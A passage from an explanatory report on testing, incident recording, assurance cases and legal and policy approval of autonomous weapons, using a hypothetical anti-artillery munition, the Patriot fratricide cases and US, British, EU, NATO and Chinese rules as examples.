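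An interceptor that attacks drones over empty fields poses less risk to civilians than a munition that attacks vehicles on roads. Using combat experience to improve the interceptor is therefore more acceptable, although the Patriot cases show that air defences can also kill the wrong people.

Wrong hits are also harder to count than correct ones. Suppose munitions hit 500 guns and 100 other vehicles. If the army confirms 80% of the hits on guns but only 20% of the others, its record will contain 400 correct hits and 20 wrong ones. Wrong hits will then make up 5% of the record, although they were 17% of all hits. A crew has good reason to report a destroyed gun, while the survivors of a mistaken attack may have no way to reach anyone who keeps the records. The Patriot errors were hard to miss because air forces notice the loss of their own aircraft.

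Frequent revisions weaken the statistics further, because each version is a different system. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions a week for a year without a failure. If the software never changed, the 52,000 launches would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.006%. If engineers updated it every week, the latest version would have only 1,000 launches, which would support a limit of about 0.3%, roughly 50 times as high. Reviewers also have to decide when a series of changes amounts to a new weapon.

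Combat can reveal failures that trials missed, but it is a poor way to establish that a new version is safe. Before each release, engineers can repeat the proofs of R1 and R2 and run the recogniser on stored pictures. With enough automation, these checks could take hours rather than months, so engineers should rarely skip them, even for an urgent update.

### What an incident record should contain

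Aviation is a useful model. The Royal Air Force's board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from British and American personnel. Within 14 months, the Ministry of Defence had published the contributory factors and many of the recommendations. Readers can trace the recommendation to check every transponder after take-off to the fault that nobody noticed on the ground. Central Command took 20 months to release its summary of the F/A-18 case. The Washington Post found that the summary did not explain why the operators were fooled.

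A similar record for autonomous weapons would need at least five entries. Each could help to answer a question that the cases above leave open or that investigators struggled to settle:

| Entry | What to record for the munition | Question it could help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Digital fingerprints of the code and recogniser, and all settings | Which criteria and codes was the Patriot battery using? |
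| Inputs | Pictures, positions and messages, with times | Did the radar track the F/A-18 or a false missile? |
| Decision log | Labels, scores, operating mode and the result of each rule | Did automatic mode fire without an order to attack? |
| Operator action | What the display showed, what the operator did and when | Did the Patriot crew have 10 seconds or a minute? |
| Verified outcome | What the weapon hit, who established this and how | How many of the 200,000 reported drone hits were on the intended targets? |

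The record should allow "unknown" as an outcome. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 hits and confirm that 700 were guns and 20 were other vehicles, but cannot identify the remaining 280. The share of wrong hits is then between 2% and 30%. If the army leaves out the unknown cases, it will report 2.8%, which is close to the best case.

Armies should also record launches that end without an attack, because analysts need the total number of launches to calculate error rates. They should record near misses too, which civil aviation collects as early warnings. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War that Patriot's classification errors had nearly caused attacks on friendly aircraft. A systematic record of those cases could have given the US Army 12 years to act before Patriot shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

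People are more willing to report mistakes if the report won't be used to punish them, so civil aviation separates safety investigations from decisions about blame. Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a list of the conditions in which the recogniser fails would help an enemy to deceive it. Armed forces could restrict the full record to testers and investigators and publish a summary, as Britain did for the Tornado.

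### Testing after acceptance

Service records show only the situations that arise in use, so testers also need to create others. The Department of Defense expects that future autonomous systems will probably need testing after the armed forces accept them. It recommends continuous monitoring through data logs, telemetry and user feedback, along with regular tests in realistic and unusual scenarios. It also wants red teams to attack systems in service. It warns that this work requires permanent staff and funding, may disrupt operations, and creates a store of sensitive data to protect.

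Testers could take a few of the munitions from storage each month, run new pictures from the front through their recognisers, and fly some with inert warheads against the latest decoys. Munitions that return without attacking could supply many of the pictures, which people would have to label.

Monitoring works best if testers decide beforehand what result will trigger an investigation. Suppose the recogniser normally mislabels 1% of other vehicles as guns, and testers check 500 of those other vehicles every month, so they expect about five errors. If they investigate whenever they find 11 or more, they will raise a false alarm in about 1% of months. If a new kind of camouflage triples the error rate, they will have about an 88% chance of noticing it in the first month.

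Once a problem is identified, someone has to correct it. Hawley found that when a US Army test revealed faulty equipment, the programme manager had to produce a repair plan, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. When the same test revealed poor training, the evaluator believed it had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible.

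## Combining the evidence: assurance cases and operating limits

The munition's reviewers may by now have diagrams, proofs, trial results and records from service. Each covers a different part of the weapon and relies on its own assumptions. An assurance case is a structured argument that links this evidence to a claim about the whole munition. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

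### The parts of a case

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, builds a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the munition never attacks outside its area". Evidence is factual material, such as a flight log, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assumption is a claim that the case uses without justification. The US Army's belief that operators would correct Patriot's mistakes was such an assumption.

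A counter-argument, or "defeater", is a reason to doubt part of the case. It may rebut a claim. For example, a flight that ended in an attack outside the area would rebut the claim about the boundary. It may also undercut the argument without showing that the claim is false. If the tracking radar on the range turns out to be badly calibrated, the munition may still have stayed inside its area, but the flight logs are no longer reliable evidence that it did.

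Hawkins lists five possible responses to a counter-argument. Developers can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, justify their confidence in the part under challenge, require something of the operators, or monitor the system in service. In Hawkins's example, the developers of an insulin pump list three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps then reveals a fourth, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. The developers add it to the case, but they must also justify how they compiled the list and give users a way to report hazards that are still missing.

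### A case for the munition

Suppose the main claim is that the munition is acceptable for attacking one type of self-propelled gun in open desert, by day and in clear weather. The case divides this claim into the four requirements:

| Requirement | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| R1: area and time | Proof, plus tests with deliberate faults | Navigation error stays below 10 metres |
| R2: abort | Proof, plus tests with deliberate faults | Every route to weapon release is in the diagram |
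| R3: label and score | Proof of the rule, plus measured recognition errors | The test pictures resemble those in the mission |
| R4: lawful target | Operating limits, human planning and trial results | What the planners knew is still true at the moment of attack |

The fault tests for R1 and R2 check whether the assumptions behind the proofs hold. Testers can cut power to the satellite receiver, send it false signals, overload the processor and deliver an abort at the worst moment. They can't try every form of jamming, so the assurance case should list the ones they used.

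For R3, the proof covers only the comparison of the label and the score, so the case also includes the recogniser's measured error rate at each score level. The Department of Defense recommends a method for this part of a case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method as a series of argument patterns and a process for producing the evidence while developers build the component.

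R4 has no overall proof. Planners choose an area where every gun of the listed type belongs to the enemy and where recent surveillance shows no civilians. Trials show how often the recogniser mistakes other vehicles for guns.

The weakest part of the assurance case is the assumption that the planners' information is still true when the munition attacks. A gun crew may surrender after launch, or a bus may drive into the area. The munition cannot reliably recognise either event, and its trials have not measured how often it would fail to do so. An operator watching the images can help only while the radio link works. Better proofs of R1 would not make this assumption safer, so further work should focus on more recent surveillance or a shorter flight.

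### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose the proof of R1 is valid, but in a test on the range, false satellite signals produce a navigation error of 60 metres. The proof's assumption about navigation error is then wrong for this kind of jamming, so the proof no longer shows that R1 holds under it. Engineers can reuse the same reasoning with a larger error, but the munition would then have to be more than 61 metres inside the boundary before releasing its weapon, instead of 11.

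Suppose the munition completes 10,000 simulated flights without a failure but fails on one of 20 live flights. The simulated flights support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.03%. Even at that limit, the chance of any failure in 20 flights would be only 0.6%. Once testers have ruled out a fault in their own instruments, they should trust the live result over the simulator, because simulated results count as evidence only if the simulator predicts real flights. Reviewers should also stop relying on the simulator for similar conditions in which nobody has flown the munition.

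If the munition instead fails in simulation but passes 20 live flights, the flights do not justify dismissing the failure. The simulator may have reached a rare condition that 20 flights would probably miss, so engineers need to find the cause first.

A high benchmark score may be consistent with a poor service record. Suppose the recogniser labels 99% of guns and 99% of other vehicles correctly on a benchmark, but investigators find that 30 of 100 hits were on the wrong vehicles. The benchmark predicts about that many wrong hits if only 23 of every 1,000 vehicles in the area are guns. A 99% score therefore does not mean that 99% of attacks will be correct. If 100 of every 1,000 vehicles are guns, however, the benchmark predicts only about eight wrong hits in 100. The service record should then outweigh the benchmark as a guide to that area, provided that the investigators chose the 100 hits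 fairly.

A good service record deserves less weight, because years without a disaster cannot refute specific evidence of a hazard, especially if an aircraft is ageing and its crews are using it more heavily. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*, found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In a later speech, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave noted that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had raised no alarm.

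### What a narrower claim costs

Operating limits replace a claim nobody can show, that the munition attacks only lawful targets everywhere, with one that people can test. One such claim is that, in a specified type of desert, by day, in clear weather and within ten minutes of a survey that found no civilians, fewer than one attack in 200 hits anything other than the listed gun. By the zero-failure bound, about 600 independent trial attacks without a wrong hit would support this claim at 95% confidence. Lawyers would still have to decide whether attacking the correct gun is lawful.

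Each limit makes the munition less useful. Suppose the weather is clear 60% of the time, daylight lasts for 40% of the day and half the enemy's guns are in areas without civilians. If these factors are independent, the munition is usable on 12% of occasions. The time limit reduces its usefulness further by shrinking the area it can search. Flying at 50 metres a second and searching a strip 200 metres wide, the munition covers 36 square kilometres in an hour but only 6 square kilometres in ten minutes.

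The larger navigation margin also reduces the area available for attacks. In a search area two kilometres square, a margin of 11 metres leaves about 98% of the area, one of 61 metres leaves 88%, and one of 301 metres leaves 49%.

An enemy who learns the limits can reduce the munition's usefulness further by moving guns at night or placing them near houses. Commanders will then be tempted to use the munition outside those limits, in conditions the evidence doesn't cover.

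### How the munition would know it had left its limits

The crew can check some limits before launch, but conditions may change during the flight. Bloomfield and colleagues propose several kinds of monitor, or "guard", for a learned component. An environmental guard checks for conditions in which the component performs badly, a health guard checks for instability in the component, and a behaviour guard checks the component's inputs and outputs against fixed bounds.

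Some limits are easy to monitor and others are nearly impossible:

| Limit | Possible check in flight | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | A light sensor | Deep shadow around the target |
| Navigation error below 10 metres | Comparison of satellite and inertial positions | False signals that drift slowly |
| Familiar weather and terrain | A detector of unusual pictures | Small changes that still confuse the recogniser |
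| No new decoys | None that is reliable | A decoy that looks like a familiar gun |
| No civilians nearby | Another recogniser | People under trees or inside buildings |

A detector of unusual pictures usually has to be a learned component itself. In one method that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, a network produces a prediction P and a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the developers score the mixture cP + (1 − c)T, where T is the correct answer. A low c improves the score of a wrong prediction by mixing in more of the correct answer, but it also adds a penalty, so the network learns to report low confidence mainly when it is likely to be wrong. The resulting c is not a probability, so testers have to find a suitable threshold by experiment and repeat the work whenever the network changes.

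Another method alters the image features that most influence the recogniser's label and counts how often the label stays the same. This can reveal an unstable label, but the recogniser may give an unfamiliar object the same wrong label every time. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore advise combining this method with other guards. They also prefer guards without learned components where possible, because a guard needs stronger evidence than the component it monitors.

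Even a fairly good detector will miss some flights outside the limits and stop some within them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flights run into snow, which is outside the limits, and the detector stops 90% of those flights but also 10% of the others. It then ends 45 flights correctly and 95 unnecessarily, while five munitions continue searching in snow. A stricter threshold would stop more of those five but also end more flights unnecessarily. The munition already has a reasonable fallback when the detector stops a flight: it flies to its safe point and disarms.

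### Licensing a weapon one task at a time

Approval can widen as evidence accumulates. Tate, Grier and colleagues proposed this in an Institute for Defense Analyses paper, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), which compares approval to a driving licence. A licence covers certain vehicles, roads and purposes, and a motorcycle or a bus requires a different one. It is granted when there is enough assurance for the purpose, which need not amount to proof beyond all doubt.

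In their example, a reconnaissance drone has trouble with high winds and tall obstacles. Its first licence covers light winds over flat ground. Intermediate licences add either stronger winds or obstructed ground, but not both, and only the last licence covers general use. The armed forces could field the drone under an early licence if the restricted version was useful enough, then use data from its missions to support a wider one. In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) adds that an authority might license only particular combinations of people and machines.

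The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook includes a similar method, task-based certification. Testers assess whether a system can perform the tasks its mission requires, instead of only passing or failing it on each requirement. They divide complex tasks into smaller ones, define measures such as accuracy and safety, and certify more tasks as the system matures. They do not certify tasks on which the system has not proved trustworthy. The department acknowledges that realistic scenarios are hard to develop and that judging complex decisions can be subjective.

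Certification of the munition might begin with uncovered guns in the desert by day. If later certificates added darkness and camouflage netting separately, the munition would still not be certified for netted guns in darkness. A good average over several tasks should never make up for a breach of R1 or R2.

After watching someone drive for 40 minutes, an examiner can assume abilities that the test didn't cover, such as knowing that a child may follow a ball into the road and probably slowing down in fog. Testers can't assume the same of a machine. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, warn that when machines take over such work, testers need explicit evidence about failures that human training and common sense used to prevent. A recogniser that passes its tests in the desert may encode nothing about what a gun is for or whether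 its crew might surrender. One built on a broader model might handle more situations, but testers would have to show that it does.

One examination can cover a thousand munitions that use the same recogniser, but Sparrow and colleagues point out that identical machines may all fail together.

Tate proposes compensating for the missing common sense by recording a system's internal steps and checking that it consistently acts for the right reasons. A system that does so is more likely to behave well in situations nobody tested. This approach, like the cognitive instrumentation that the Department of Defense recommends, works much better for the munition's decision rules than for its recogniser.

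### Objections to assurance cases

People who write an assurance case for a weapon usually want the weapon approved, so they may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept this as a credible objection, although they reject the criticism that developers write cases only at the end of a project.

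As a remedy, Hawkins proposes that developers look for counter-arguments each time they add a level to the case, and record how they answered them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming the practice, also calls for a systematic search for counter-arguments, including whole "countercases". For the munition, a separate team could write the strongest case that the weapon is unfit for use. This would reduce the bias, but a team from the same organisation may overlook the same problems as the developers.

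Another objection is that nobody knows how to calculate confidence in a whole case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study by Graydon and Holloway (2016), examined 12 methods and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce. Some methods concealed missing or contrary evidence. If a method averaged the support for each hazard, a case with full support on 20 hazards and none on the 21st would score about 95%, even if the 21st were an attack on civilians.

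Supporters of Assurance 2.0 argue that no single measurement can express confidence, a point *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that the framework leaves reviewers to set specific thresholds for how much confidence is enough. A sensible approach is to give numbers where trials support them, such as the rate of wrong labels, and to list the remaining doubts in words. Reviewers should set the thresholds before they see the results.

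The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft is the standard example of paperwork in place of evidence. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. However, according to Hawkins, Haddon-Cave's review found that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft.

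Both points can be true, because the format does not make anyone look for danger. One practical test is whether work on the case has led to changes in the weapon. If two years of work on the munition's case have not altered a margin, a limit or a line of code, reviewers should suspect that the case only documents a decision already made.

### Which changes should reopen the case

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) warns that a change to a system or its learned components can invalidate a case that reviewers have already accepted. They should reopen every claim that depends on what changed:

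| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Correction to the decision rules | Proofs of R1 to R3, timing, and routes to weapon release |
| Retrained recogniser | Errors in every approved condition, score thresholds, guards and R4 |
| New camera | The same items, plus the simulator's pictures |
| New region or season | Recognition errors, navigation error and the planning assumptions |
| New type of target | Training data, recognition errors, limits and R4 |
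| New enemy decoys or jamming | Every assumption about the enemy, although the munition is unchanged |

Retraining the recogniser leaves R1 and R2 proved, because the proofs don't depend on its labels. Engineers still need to confirm that the new version does not delay other software.

A change of mission is easy to miss because nobody edits the code. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for stationary targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could adapt their technique and judge the results. If commanders wanted to use an autonomous munition against moving guns, testers would have to supply much of that judgement in advance. The department also warns that outdated or excessive retesting can delay a useful capability.

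Bloomfield and colleagues add accidents, security breaches, audits, new laws and replacement parts to the events that should prompt a review. Tate and colleagues note that when requirements change, engineers have to change the design and then license it again. Software can help by recording which claims depend on which evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a tool that helps maintain a case when the requirements or the system change. Such a tool could flag the proof of R1 after a code change, but it would not detect that the enemy had started building better decoys.

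Delaying a correction to check it has its own risks. If the current version hits the wrong vehicle on one launch in 50, and crews launch 100 munitions a week, three weeks of checks will mean about six more wrong hits. The authorities can respond faster by changing the operating limits. If the errors occur only in snow, the authorities can withdraw approval for use in snow that day and leave the rest of the approval in force while engineers test the correction.

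## What approving officials and commanders need

An assurance case for the munition has several readers. Lawyers decide whether a state could lawfully use such a weapon, senior officials decide whether to develop and field it, and a commander decides whether to launch it over a particular area on a particular day. The commander has to deal with any doubts the lawyers and officials leave unresolved, and has the least time to do so.

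### What a legal reviewer has to find out

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This process is called a weapons review. The duty begins when a state studies a possible weapon, so lawyers can ask for changes before it is built. The treaty sets no procedure and does not require states to publish their findings. Britain, Russia, China and most European countries are parties. The United States is not, but the Department of Defense requires legal reviews under its own rules whenever the armed forces buy or modify an autonomous weapon.

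Reviewers consider how a state expects to use the weapon, not every way someone could misuse it. They ask, among other things, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. For a new rifle cartridge, they can answer most of these questions from a description, accuracy measurements and tests of the wounds it causes. The munition's warhead is no harder to assess. But the recogniser does part of the aiming, and reviewers can learn almost nothing from a description about how well it works.

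Two munitions with the same description can differ in ways that only performance data reveal. Suppose two suppliers each offer a munition that finds and attacks one model of self-propelled gun. Both munitions label 99% of those guns correctly, but the first mislabels 0.05% of other vehicles as guns and the second mislabels 5%. In an area with ten guns among 1,000 vehicles, about 95% of the first munition's "gun" labels will be correct, against about 17% of the second's. A lawyer could reasonably approve the first for such an area, with suitable limits. The second would mostly attack vehicles its users never meant to hit, so they could hardly claim to be directing it at a military objective.

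The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews lists the accuracy of the targeting mechanism among the facts to examine. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers also need to know where and in what season testers measured that accuracy.

Autonomy also means that some legal judgements must be made earlier. A soldier about to fire at a gun can wait if a bus arrives, but if the munition finds the target itself, there may be nobody able to delay the attack. The reviewer therefore has to ask which legal duties the crew can still perform after launch and which they must complete beforehand. Lawyers can make approval conditional on operating limits, but they cannot decide in advance whether the civilian harm from an attack would be excessive, because that depends on the circumstances of the attack.

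### What the Pentagon requires of testers

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. For the munition, commanders and operators might exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target before launch.

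The testing section covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the armed forces buy them. Testers must verify hardware and software, run realistic trials, look for unexpected emergent behaviour and repeatedly test resistance to cyberattack. They must also check that any AI meets its design requirements for robustness and that engineers can rapidly reprogram it with new input data.

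After initial operational testing, the directive requires further tests to confirm that any change to the system has not degraded "critical safety features". Testers have to identify new operating states, meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status. If an update adds a fifth phase to the munition's decision rules, in which the munition waits for an operator's answer, testers may have to examine that phase separately. If an update changes which moves between states are permitted, they may have to test the whole system again.

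This suits the decision rules better than the recogniser. Retraining the recogniser can triple its error rate without adding a state or changing any permitted move. The general duty to test changes still applies, but the department does not define "critical safety feature". A programme manager could argue that the term covers the abort command and the boundary check but not the rate at which the recogniser mistakes lorries for guns. Before the first update, reviewers should settle in writing what the term covers.

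The duty to show that a weapon can be reprogrammed quickly has a similar weakness. Engineers need that ability to correct a dangerous fault, but each correction produces a new version with little test evidence of its own. A demonstration of rapid reprogramming should therefore include testing the new version. If engineers can retrain the recogniser in a day but testers need six weeks to measure its errors, the whole correction takes six weeks and a day.

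### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive stated that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that autonomous weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. The policy section of the 2023 directive states instead that these measures will "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The testing section still uses "ensure", so the 2023 directive contains both standards.

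The newer wording is more accurate, since no number of trials can ensure that a recogniser will behave as expected in a new war. Someone must still decide how much confidence is enough, and the directive gives no figure. The department did instruct its under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also requires testing standards to match the possible consequences of an unintended attack.

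A threshold based on consequences must account for how many munitions an army will launch. If officials accept an average of one unintended attack per campaign, the failure rate for 500 launches can be no higher than 0.2%, and testers would need about 1,500 flights without a failure to support that limit at 95% confidence. For 5,000 launches, the limit falls to 0.02% and the number of flights rises to about 15,000. Evidence that is sufficient for a small trial deployment can therefore be too weak to support mass use of the same munition.

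The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking. This definition is sensible, but it makes the acceptable level a matter of judgement. An official who approves the munition should record the level chosen, the reasons for it and the evidence that the munition meets it. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the official was misled by the evidence or knowingly accepted a high risk.

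### Two reviews by senior officials

The munition would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means making it available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The table summarises the main items that the Department of Defense lists for them to verify:

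| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations with the interfaces, training and doctrine show that people can exercise it |
| Time, area and other limits | The munition will finish within them, stop, or ask the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
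| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Correcting faults | No separate item | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough |
| Later changes | No separate item | A monitoring regime is in place |
| Law | Preliminary review complete | Legal review complete |

The last column, which covers review before fielding, does not directly include whether the munition will stay inside its area or how it will limit the risk to civilians. Before development, officials can judge these only from a design, but before fielding they could have trial results on both. The general policy still requires sufficient confidence about time and area, and a thorough test report would cover both area and civilian risk. Officials should explicitly request results on each.

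At the second review, officials must also verify that testing assesses the munition's performance. A competent assessment with poor results would satisfy the literal wording of this item. Officials judge whether the results are good enough under the broader requirement of sufficient confidence, which is another reason to set the threshold before the trials.

An approval covers later versions unless they differ substantially in their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The directive does not define "substantially". A working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs a review, but only when a service or agency asks. If engineers retrain the recogniser every month, 12 small changes in a year could add up to a very different weapon without any one triggering a review. Officials could prevent this by comparing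 each new version with the one they approved, instead of with last month's.

### Exemptions and waivers

The Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior reviews, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and fire only at equipment
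- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Exempting defensive weapons from the senior reviews makes practical sense, because a crew facing 30 incoming missiles cannot approve each shot and most objects flying towards a warship at high speed are dangerous. But Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. So an exemption is not evidence that a weapon is less likely to hit the wrong target.

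The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on who selects the target, even if the technology is identical. If the operator picks out one gun in a picture and the munition uses its recogniser to find that gun again during its dive, the munition is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The recogniser can still confuse the gun with a crane lorry parked beside it. The operator's choice greatly reduces the number of vehicles the munition could attack by mistake, but testers still have to measure how often it switches from the chosen gun to another vehicle.

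In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews if any one of the officials who conduct them requests it. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver, but its testing section and the separate duty to conduct legal reviews still apply. The deputy secretary could limit the risk by setting an end date and a maximum number of launches. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the US defence authorisation act for 2026.

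Little is public about completed reviews, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much evidence officials have treated as sufficient. The directive does not require the department to publish its decisions or name the weapons it has examined. The defence act for 2025 requires periodic reports to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but these need not be public. Some prominent programmes may not need the reviews. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft, for example, would probably count as semi-autonomous because Air Force policy is that an operator decides on every weapon release.

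### American rules under revision

In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new text, or what that text would require of testers. The defence act for 2024 requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive.

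Debate about the rewrite has been partly about definitions, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing ones. The definitions directly affect testing because they determine which weapons get a senior review. If a new directive counted the munition as semi-autonomous whenever an operator named a type of vehicle, the munition would lose both reviews without any change to its recogniser. A bill before the U.S. Congress uses much the same definition of an autonomous weapon as the 2023 directive, so a new directive and a new law could define the term differently.

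The department is reorganising to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2 December 2026) describes guidance for setting up a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

Several proposals in Congress would put requirements for these weapons into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a framework that stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility. The framework largely follows language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The committee's proposals included testing criteria and a repository of incidents. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy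 and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, *S. 4697* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on design and safety requirements.

According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, the House committee's version took a broader approach to incidents and would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and remedy AI problems across the department. The programme would cover office software as well as weapons, so its records might not include what an autonomous weapon hit or who confirmed it.

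The negotiated bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December. No section heading in its first two titles, on procurement and on research and testing, mentions the Senate's testing criteria for autonomous weapons or its incident repository. The provisions may still be in the bill, because Congress can put AI measures in a later part of a defence act, as it did in the act for 2026. Section 217 concerns a "test and evaluation repository", which could be confused with the Senate's incident repository. The House Armed Services Committee explained that a section with the same title in an earlier House version would have created a catalogue of places where the armed forces can test weapons. Such a catalogue would help testers but would not record failures.

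The bill also has sections on an alternative testing pathway for designated programmes, test corridors for small drones and standards for autonomous defences against them. Faster testing is welcome if it comes from better ranges and simulators rather than fewer trials.

Congress has already told the Defense Department to develop a more general framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures. The requirement is in Section 1533 of the 2026 act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The framework could help a buyer compare recognisers, but the chosen one would still need testing in the munition, with its camera and processor.

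### The test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently assesses for the Pentagon whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the directive, this office sets standards for operational testing of autonomous weapons and for collecting data after fielding. It approves test plans for major programmes and any others that the Department of Defense places under its oversight. A cheap munition could fall outside both groups, and the service that wants the weapon would then approve its own test plan.

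In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He also ended its contractor support and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Supporters of the cut said the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department, but some duplication is useful in testing because a second team may notice what the first overlooked or had reason to ignore. Autonomous weapons also add to the workload, since each substantial update can require new tests.

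The 2027 bill contains a section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Those reports are among the few public, independent accounts of how American weapons performed. Above all, an approving official needs someone who does not answer to the programme manager to have examined the raw trial data. If the test office lacks the staff to do this, another independent team has to do it.

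### Britain, Europe, NATO and China

Britain is bound by Article 36, and a military research centre at Shrivenham carries out its weapons reviews. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. JSP 936 covers AI throughout its life and across defence, from logistics software to weapons, and makes named senior people responsible for the risks. It is broader than the American directive, which covers only weapons but is more specific about who must approve an autonomous weapon and when. Britain has also said it opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that lets the amount of involvement vary with the situation.

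The European Union's AI Act, which sets testing and documentation duties for high-risk civilian systems, does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes. The Union has more influence through its defence fund, which cannot pay for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people. That rule affects which projects receive grants but does not provide a test for measuring control.

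NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021, including reliability, traceability and governability, and later created a board to help put them into practice. Each member still decides for itself whether to adopt a weapon, so the principles do not replace national reviews. Shared test methods could still save work. If Britain and the Netherlands bought the same munition, each could use the other's trial results, provided both knew the exact version tested and the trial conditions.

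China proposed in 2022 that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It described unacceptable weapons as having five features: lethality, no human control throughout the task, no way to terminate the weapon, indiscriminate effects, and learning that expands the weapon's abilities beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the category is very narrow. The imaginary munition would fall outside it because its crew can send an abort command, even if jamming blocked most of those commands. China has published little about how it tests autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot compare its standards of evidence with American ones.

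### The United Nations conference of November 2026

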